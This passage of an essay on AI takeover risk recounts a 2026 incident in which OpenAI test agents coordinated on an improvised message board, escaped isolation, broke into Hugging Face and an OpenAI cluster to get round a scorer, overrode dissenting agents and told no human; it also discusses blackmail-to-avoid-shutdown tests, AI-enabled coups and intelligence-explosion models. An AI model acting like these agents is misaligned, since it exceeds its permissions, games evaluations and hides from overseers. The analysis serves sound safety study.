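Competition therefore punishes carelessness about failures that are frequent and hurt the careless firm. But a takeover attempt might happen only once, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the firm, so *L* excludes that damage. A system that behaved perfectly while it waited for a good opportunity would also make *q* look very small. Firms could therefore be rational about ordinary risks and still give such a system everything it needed to take over.

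Regulators can give companies more reason to be careful about handing control to machines. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had struck her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while its more cautious rival Waymo kept expanding. The case is encouraging because people withdrew the machines' access and the more careful company did better in the market. But withdrawing access was easier because the accident happened in public and hardly anyone depended on the cars.

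The people who disagree most about how fast AI will progress agree that limits on access are worth having. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with Narayanan and several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, recommends against letting AI control critical systems on its own. Following that advice would mean giving up little today, when few such systems need AI. It would mean giving up much more in MIRI's hospital, and the people who benefit from the AI would argue against it.

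The speed of withdrawing a machine's access matters as well as the cost. Three weeks was fast enough to suspend the permits of Cruise's cars, which weren't trying to keep them. An AI with its own goals and six months' notice could use that time to copy itself, win over allies or make itself harder to replace. To be able to withdraw such a system's access, institutions would need a way to do it in minutes, and would have to practise using it.

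### Why people might use AI to seize power first

A human group might exploit automated institutions before any AI could do so alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat a takeover by people who control advanced AI as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. They point out that even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, who can abandon him. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but their coup collapsed within days. An elite KGB unit had refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which machines built to obey would have attacked.

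MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to gain control of an automated army. An insider could hide instructions in its software, an enemy state could hack it, or a sitting leader could turn it against the constitution. A company at the frontier of AI and manufacturing might build a force of its own. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar see the same danger in AI that is loyal to a leader instead of the law, AI with secret loyalties that its makers trained into it, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems.

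A coup of this kind could come earlier than a machine takeover because it has fewer conditions. Suppose again that each of the six conditions for a machine takeover has an independent probability of 0.8, so that all six hold with a probability of 0.26. A government or large company that attempts a coup already has compute and the people who supply electricity and upkeep. It also needs only obedient machines, not machines that share hostile aims. The three remaining conditions are capability, control over institutions and the failure of resistance, which all hold with a probability of 0.51. The numbers are invented, and most people who could attempt a coup never do. But the comparison shows why safer AI, in the sense of AI that reliably follows orders, could reduce the danger of a machine takeover without making a human coup less likely.

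The outcome would differ from a machine takeover, however bad it was for everyone else, because people would still decide what happened, even if only a few of them. A human ruler can change his mind, quarrel with his allies or die. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI supporters, unlike human ones, could keep the same loyalties permanently, so such a regime might last far longer than any dictatorship so far.

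A human coup carried out with AI could also lead to a machine takeover. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power this way would make it very easy for AI with aims of its own to seize power instead, because they would have to trust the systems and couldn't easily use humans to control them. For example, a dictator who had used machines to replace every soldier who might disobey him would have no troops to send if the machines disobeyed.

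## Whether machines would seek control together, judged by the incidents of 2026

A dictator's machines would turn on him only if they were pursuing a goal he hadn't given them, and capability and access don't create such a goal. The AI that adjusts Google's cooling could presumably overheat a data center, but it has no goal that doing so would serve. A takeover also requires a goal that outlasts a single agent's run, which may end within days, and many systems acting on that goal together. If only one agent among thousands were hostile, the obedient ones could guard against it.

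### Why many different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and stay switched on, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

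A machine's final goal might have little effect on whether it avoids shutdown. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If its preferences among the ten outcomes are random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite requires it to keep running. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

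But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to train systems that accept shutdown. The calculation also leaves out the risks of resistance. A robot whose goal is to deliver one cup of coffee would gain very little by fighting its owner and might lose its chance to deliver the cup. The argument is much stronger for what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, such as making money forever.

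Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, which could lead them to see people as obstacles. He points to models that tried to blackmail engineers who were going to shut them down. The best-known case was a test in which Anthropic invented a company and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result shows that a model can behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often one would.

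### Pinker's and LeCun's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such fears confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he treats intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and argues that having it doesn't make anyone want anything in particular. In his view, people have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because they evolved by competing with one another, but engineers can design intelligent machines without that desire.

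Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in a 2019 Scientific American article. They argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and that an AI wouldn't have it unless somebody built it in. LeCun also expects engineers to find and correct bad objectives in weak machines before building strong ones.

Pinker and LeCun have a good answer to stories in which machines resent people or crave status, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose robot has no urge to dominate and resists being switched off only because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Pinker also argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity wouldn't be stupid enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding a simple order. But a machine could understand the order and still do something else if its training had rewarded that instead. Much of the dispute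 therefore depends on which goals training produces, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

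The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It gave some of them enough compute to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

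OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It failed at both, and the problems began during training, two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload the store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes their messages, and restarts its tests |
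| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems and gain full control of a research cluster |
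| 19–20 July | After a security alert, OpenAI starts stopping the tests and traces the attack to its agents |

About 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs.

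### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have handed them in for full marks. Instead they spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist, and broke into another company along the way, without improving their scores.

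METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer, and much less to steal answers. It counted the motives given in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most of these agents gave several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
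| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the sorting. They didn't have time to check its work closely and couldn't rule out that it misled them. This is a concern because copies of the same model took part in the attack.

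Two thirds of these agents sought infrastructure or credentials in general, which looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody had told them to collect these, and they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has since said that agents worked hard to get better internet access because they thought it might be useful to the group.

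The agents weren't confused about what people wanted, either. In the transcripts METR checked for this, it found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task, and many wrote that it wasn't. One agent admitted the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This counts against Pinker's hope that an intelligent machine would do what people meant. He and LeCun look right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, since METR describes no such drive in the agents, but the agents still broke into two companies' systems.

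### How well they worked together

Karnofsky had no clear answer when a reader asked why AI systems would cooperate against people. In July, agents began cooperating almost as soon as they found one another. One agent that was running low on compute passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work traceable to it. The project outlasted the agent that started it, so an aim can persist beyond a single run.

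Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only other agents. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early. One that still had a lot of compute hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." As in the earlier calculation about takeover attempts, an agent that thought it had little to lose accepted poor odds.

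OpenAI thinks this habit of cooperating came from its own training. The company teaches models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and some apparently learned to look for partners even when they were supposed to work alone. If so, other companies' agents might also be willing to cooperate if they were trained similarly. But all the agents in the attack came from one company, and nearly all were copies of one model, so their behaviour is little evidence that systems from rival companies would cooperate with each other.

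The agents weren't especially well organized. Some ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. One proposed a risky step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

The group could also overcome an individual agent's objections. OpenAI describes an agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorization. Agents sometimes restrained each other too. One suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but over 90% of those already active on the board joined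 in.

None of the agents told a human. METR found only three to six that considered it. Their reasons for not reporting included that it wasn't their task and that they saw no easy way to do it. This is worrying for anyone who expects a large conspiracy to leak, but it doesn't show that a much larger one would stay secret. If none of 1,200 agents reports a plot, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, and at that rate 160,000 agents would make about 400 reports. Giving agents an obvious way to reach a person might also raise the rate.

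### The attack and the conditions for a takeover

Of the six conditions for a takeover, the agents came closest to meeting those on capability and shared aims. They spent days finding and combining previously unknown security flaws. But they were wrong about the scorer, which mattered most to their plans, and overconfident about when their computers would next restart. They did best where they could try something and immediately see whether it had worked. Machines trying to take over a country would have to judge how armies and governments would react, and could seldom test their guesses first.

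OpenAI supplied the compute, the electricity and the upkeep. By pooling the compute OpenAI had given each of them, the agents could do things that none could have done alone, but they depended on OpenAI not ending their runs. All eleven of the leading coordinators METR identified had stopped by early on 12 July, and the attack faded. Even with full control of a research cluster, the agents had access to compute but did not possess it, because the cluster was in a building that belonged to somebody else.

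The machines in these incidents had no control over institutions and made little effort to influence people. Some asked for access to private datasets, and a few got it. One chose a stolen account that looked well established because a request from it seemed more likely to succeed. This is a common kind of fraud and falls far short of winning a government ministry's support.

For most of the episode, hardly anyone was trying to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the overloaded software store in July didn't understand the significance of the messages. LeCun expects engineers to correct weak machines in time, but that depends on engineers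 telling one another what they have seen.

When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, those whose reasoning METR quotes didn't fight back. One assumed the service was down and decided to wait. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked. But agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own cluster over the following days, and METR's investigation didn't cover those break-ins. Nobody has published a comparable study of how those agents reasoned when OpenAI began to stop them.

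### Christiano's reading and a narrower one

Christiano thinks AI systems could end up fighting people without hating them. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish report on his first lecture, explains that developers reward a system for high marks, and the system may find easier ways to get them than doing what the developers wanted, like a pupil who gets hold of the answers to a test. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, when developers penalize cheating, the system sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He says people are already in an "escalating conflict" with the systems they build.

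In the same introduction, Christiano says he thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The agents found a way to communicate, gathered tools and credentials, seized computers outside the company, and then took over the cluster that ran their own evaluation. Shulman's account of a takeover begins with a similar step. Christiano thinks the attack differed from an attempted takeover mainly in that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

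Those are major omissions. A burglary and a coup can both involve lookouts, stolen keys and a forced door, but most burglars don't try to overthrow a government. Christiano's best answer is that a burglar would gain little from governing, while a system that aims for high marks could gain a lot from controlling whoever awards them. For that to apply, its aim would have to include marks beyond its present task. The agents in July were mostly trying to pass one test, and their runs ended when they submitted an answer.

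It is also unclear why they didn't treat people as obstacles. METR found that they often planned how to get past automated checks but rarely how to avoid humans. Perhaps they would not act against people even when people were in their way, or perhaps people were seldom in their way. The investigation didn't examine whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

A narrower reading is that the attack was determined cheating in a badly secured test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it explored what it could do. OpenAI blames the attack on rewards for cheating, impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before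 the breach.

In a related explanation quoted by CBS News, Moshe Vardi says AI can cause chaos without planning to because it lacks the common sense to see unstated limits. An AI told to collect data may break into websites to get it. That may explain many accidents, but it fits this one badly, because ExploitGym's instructions stated the limits and the agents discussed them at length before ignoring them.

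The narrower reading seems to explain the July events better, because it doesn't assume the agents had any ambition beyond the test. It is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence doesn't require malice, and these agents knowingly broke rules, gathered resources and recruited one another for a test score. Christiano told BetaKit that incidents like this had done "very small-scale harms", but he worries about much more powerful systems that have learned the same habits on a wider range of tasks.

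### What tests can show about machines' aims

Other incidents make it unlikely that a single strange model is to blame. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%) of a test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations the company had set up wrongly. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

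However, all of these cases come from hacking tests, in which people had told the agents to break into something. If a test is set up wrongly, a model may even mistake a real company for part of the exercise. An agent that oversteps the limits of a hacking test wouldn't necessarily seek control while answering customers' emails. These incidents are fairly good evidence that agents will break rules to finish a task, but weak evidence about whether they have goals beyond it.

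Leaving out safeguards makes a test harder to interpret, because what a model is inclined to do depends on the setting. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Most people who use AI at work are therefore dealing with agents much less likely to do this than the ones in the test. But developers run their newest models internally before customers get them, and in July the internal setting had fewer safeguards.

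A hundredfold drop may also help less than it seems, because a few agents can start something that hundreds then join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a similar episode and a company launches 30,000 agents. The chance that at least one agent starts an episode is 95%. Safeguards that make each agent a hundred times less likely to start one reduce that chance to 3%, but if the company launches another 30,000 agents every day, the chance reaches 59% within thirty days. The company would then have to catch the first few agents before others joined them, as OpenAI could have done in May.

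## Whether existing compute could produce a superintelligence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on chips that can also run their successors. Better software gets more out of the same hardware, so the next model can be more capable without anyone building another data centre. Compute and superintelligence therefore aren't true alternatives. If existing hardware can support an intelligence explosion through better software alone, access to enough compute is a route to superintelligence. A takeover that began with human-level systems and a lot of chips might involve a superintelligence before it ended.

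### A feedback loop that needs no new chips

Good's ultraintelligent machine could also design better hardware. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves itself only by finding better ways to train and run AI on the same chips.

Software already improves quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompts, provide another threefold gain. The compute needed to run a model is falling too. If it fell a thousandfold, the chips that could run 160,000 copies of a model for a year could run 160 million, about half the population that Karnofsky starts with. At the fourfold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues estimate, this would take five years, even without an intelligence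 explosion.

An explosion requires the improvement itself to speed up. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be research effort. In a standard model from growth economics, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort, much like the λ that Ord measured for groups of agents. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software gets better. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, *R* grows in step with *A*, because better software means more AI work. The equation then becomes

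growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ/β exceeds 1 and slows if it is less than 1. In the table, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of *A* is assumed to take six months.

| λ | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.93 | Half the starting rate | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | Unchanged | 5.0 years |
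| 0.6 | 1.07 | Twice the starting rate | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 32 times the starting rate | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, and every row of the table reaches that within seven years. Crossing the threshold therefore matters less than people on both sides tend to think. With λ at 0.6, there is technically an explosion, but for the first few years it would look like ordinary fast progress. An explosion sudden enough to give Bostrom's leading project a decisive lead needs λ well above β.

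The model doesn't specify how *A* relates to intelligence. A thousandfold gain in *A* might produce a far more intelligent mind, or one that is no more intelligent but runs at a thousandth of the price.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of an intelligence explosion are much too confident that self-improving machines would improve faster and faster until they were far more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs a lot of evidence, and that the arguments of Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers don't provide it.

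He has four more specific reasons for doubt. Ideas get harder to find. A process with many parts can be held up by the slowest one. Chips and electricity are expensive and run into physical limits. Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, for example, exponentially more computation has produced only steady gains in rating.

The chess example depends heavily on whether the scale is rating points or odds of winning. Every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Nobody knows which scale would suit the ability to take over a country. A software-only explosion avoids the cost of new chips by definition, so the most important objections here are those about ideas and slow parts.

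The best-known evidence on ideas comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Returns diminished less severely than that figure might suggest, because density doubled about 21 times over the same period while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. For growth to stay constant, as it roughly did, λ/β must equal the ratio of those two numbers of doublings, which is 5.

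So if chips could have done the research themselves, with effort doubling whenever density did, progress would have sped up enormously even though ideas were getting much harder to find. This is the main reply to Thorstad's point about ideas. The 5 isn't an estimate for AI software, since chip researchers also had ever more expensive factories. But evidence that research needs more and more people doesn't by itself count against an explosion, because the number of researchers would grow too.

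Estimates for software are lower and less certain. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho of Epoch AI estimated λ/β at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The estimates differ partly because fields differ and partly because researchers don't agree on how to count research effort. Past researchers also had more compute every year, so the estimates depend on how much of the progress is attributed to the researchers rather than to the added compute.

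Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, though it notes that this conclusion relies on limited data and simplified models.

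Thorstad could also be right about the strong claim and people could still be in danger. λ/β might start above 1 and fall below it after a few doublings, as the easy improvements ran out. The explosion would then fizzle, but perhaps only after producing a system that people couldn't control.

### Research that runs short of chips or people

Thorstad's point about slow parts is harder to answer. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million researchers sharing one cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

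Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that labour and compute replace each other poorly. If labour *L* and compute *C* have equal weights and both start at 1, research input is

*R* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*)

With compute fixed at 1, ten times as much labour raises research input to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited AI labour can't raise it past 2.

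*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that if the elasticity is below 1, growth can keep speeding up only if each idea makes the next one easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, compute is no longer a serious limit, and an explosion requires only that λ/β exceed 1, as in the simple model.

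Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the equation, in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45. More labour always helps, but with compute fixed, software progress grows only about half as fast as labour. With those weights, λ/β would have to exceed about 1.8, which is above Davidson and Houlden's median.

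The elasticity is therefore crucial, but nobody has measured it well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates it from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The estimate is about 2.6 with the ordinary measure of compute, but close to zero when compute is measured relative to the size of the largest training runs.

The two estimates disagree because they make different assumptions about experiments. If researchers can use a small model to learn whether an idea will work in a large one, a company with more compute can test many more ideas. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, each test needs more compute with every new generation of models, and extra compute allows few extra tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to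 grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

People could also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates a ceiling on research while some tasks still need humans. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the elasticity between tasks, σ, is below 1. However much compute there is, research capacity can't exceed

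*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where *L* is now human labour alone. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times the human level when AI can do half of the tasks, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. An AI that can do half of a researcher's job may therefore seem disappointing, while the step from 90% to 99% could change everything. It also makes progress hard to extrapolate, because most of the effect comes at the end.

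Takahashi argues that an agent with fixed resources soon has to invent new hardware to get much better, and that experiments on new hardware can't run faster than the physical processes involved. He makes an exception for software that is still poorly optimized, which could be a very large exception. He assumes that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts. Over twenty years, that comes to about 6×10^24 calculations, an eightieth of the FLOP used to train Grok 4. The comparison is loose, since a child also inherits the results of evolution. But if it is even roughly right, current chips could run or train far better minds than current software allows.

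### What outsiders found at Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research looked real but weak. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though people still supervised this work and the company's own models did the rating. Its public risk report that August found no sustained doubling of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In September, Cunningham and others judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for an explosion.

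Anthropic was less certain than it sounded. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements. Brinsa writes that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later read the private version and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

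METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make a marked acceleration unlikely.

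The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report how much the result depends on its inputs.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
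| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work, such as judging how a government would react to a threat, may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look better than it is. METR also lists errors in the opposite direction, including signs that some growth rates have risen further.

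Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic could remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defended the decision by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up might give other developers a roadmap. He also interpreted METR as concluding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

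METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

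AI progress can speed up because of a new method, even if AI isn't doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People largely invented that method. The acceleration at Anthropic could partly have a similar cause.

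Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gave a similar reason for doubting an earlier claim of a fourfold gain.

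A fourfold productivity gain is also a stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one meaning, that the company would find AI as useful as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A programmer who produces code four times as fast isn't necessarily four times as productive in that sense. Anthropic said that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true gain.

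Tadepalli argues that even METR's 80% is too high an estimate of AI's share of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to give them more compute for experiments, because ideas are of little use until someone tests them. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Counting the extra compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can use more compute for experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. But if Tadepalli is right, much of the speed-up needed more chips, so the speed-up is weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips.

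### What a doubled pace says about the next year

Two models fit the doubling at Anthropic but predict very different effects from further gains in labour productivity. In Greenblatt's equation, labour has to become about 3.5 times as productive to double progress at fixed compute. Another tenfold gain in productivity would raise progress to about seven times the original rate. In the model with an elasticity of 0.5, labour that is 12 times as productive, as the employees claim, makes progress 1.85 times as fast. Another tenfold gain would add only 7%, because progress would already be close to the maximum that fixed compute allows.

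METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, which counts somewhat against the second model. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

Acceleration while AI is taking over research is also weak evidence about λ/β. Moving work from a few thousand people to tens of thousands of agents raises research effort whether or not the process can sustain itself. Once agents do nearly all the work, that boost ends, and further growth depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A company's research could therefore become two or three times faster and then slow down again.

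Many forecasters expect more. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's measure and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027. Todd doubted the earlier survey, which makes his extrapolation more interesting, but the measure has existed for only months, and "leading" a task under supervision is some way from doing it alone. Christiano is impressed that the pace appears to have doubled despite diminishing returns and limits on compute, and thinks ten years of progress in one is possible. The doubling is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, though the evidence comes from one company and only part of it is public.

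### Whose chips an explosion would use

A software-only explosion would still need a lot of existing chips. A million dollars a year might pay for a few hundred hidden agents, but that would leave no compute for experiments, and the agents would probably have to start from weaker open models. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents use its best models, and the company pays for the compute. If existing compute does produce a superintelligence, it will most likely happen inside a company that is trying to improve its product, where the machines already have all the access they would need.

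That makes the chips an obvious place to intervene, and Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours regulations that restrict compute for research. Their effect depends on the same elasticity. Suppose AI has made labour 12 times as productive and a government halves a company's experimental compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, research slows by almost half. In Greenblatt's equation it slows by only 27%. The more easily AI labour can replace compute, the less a restriction would slow research and the more likely a software explosion becomes.
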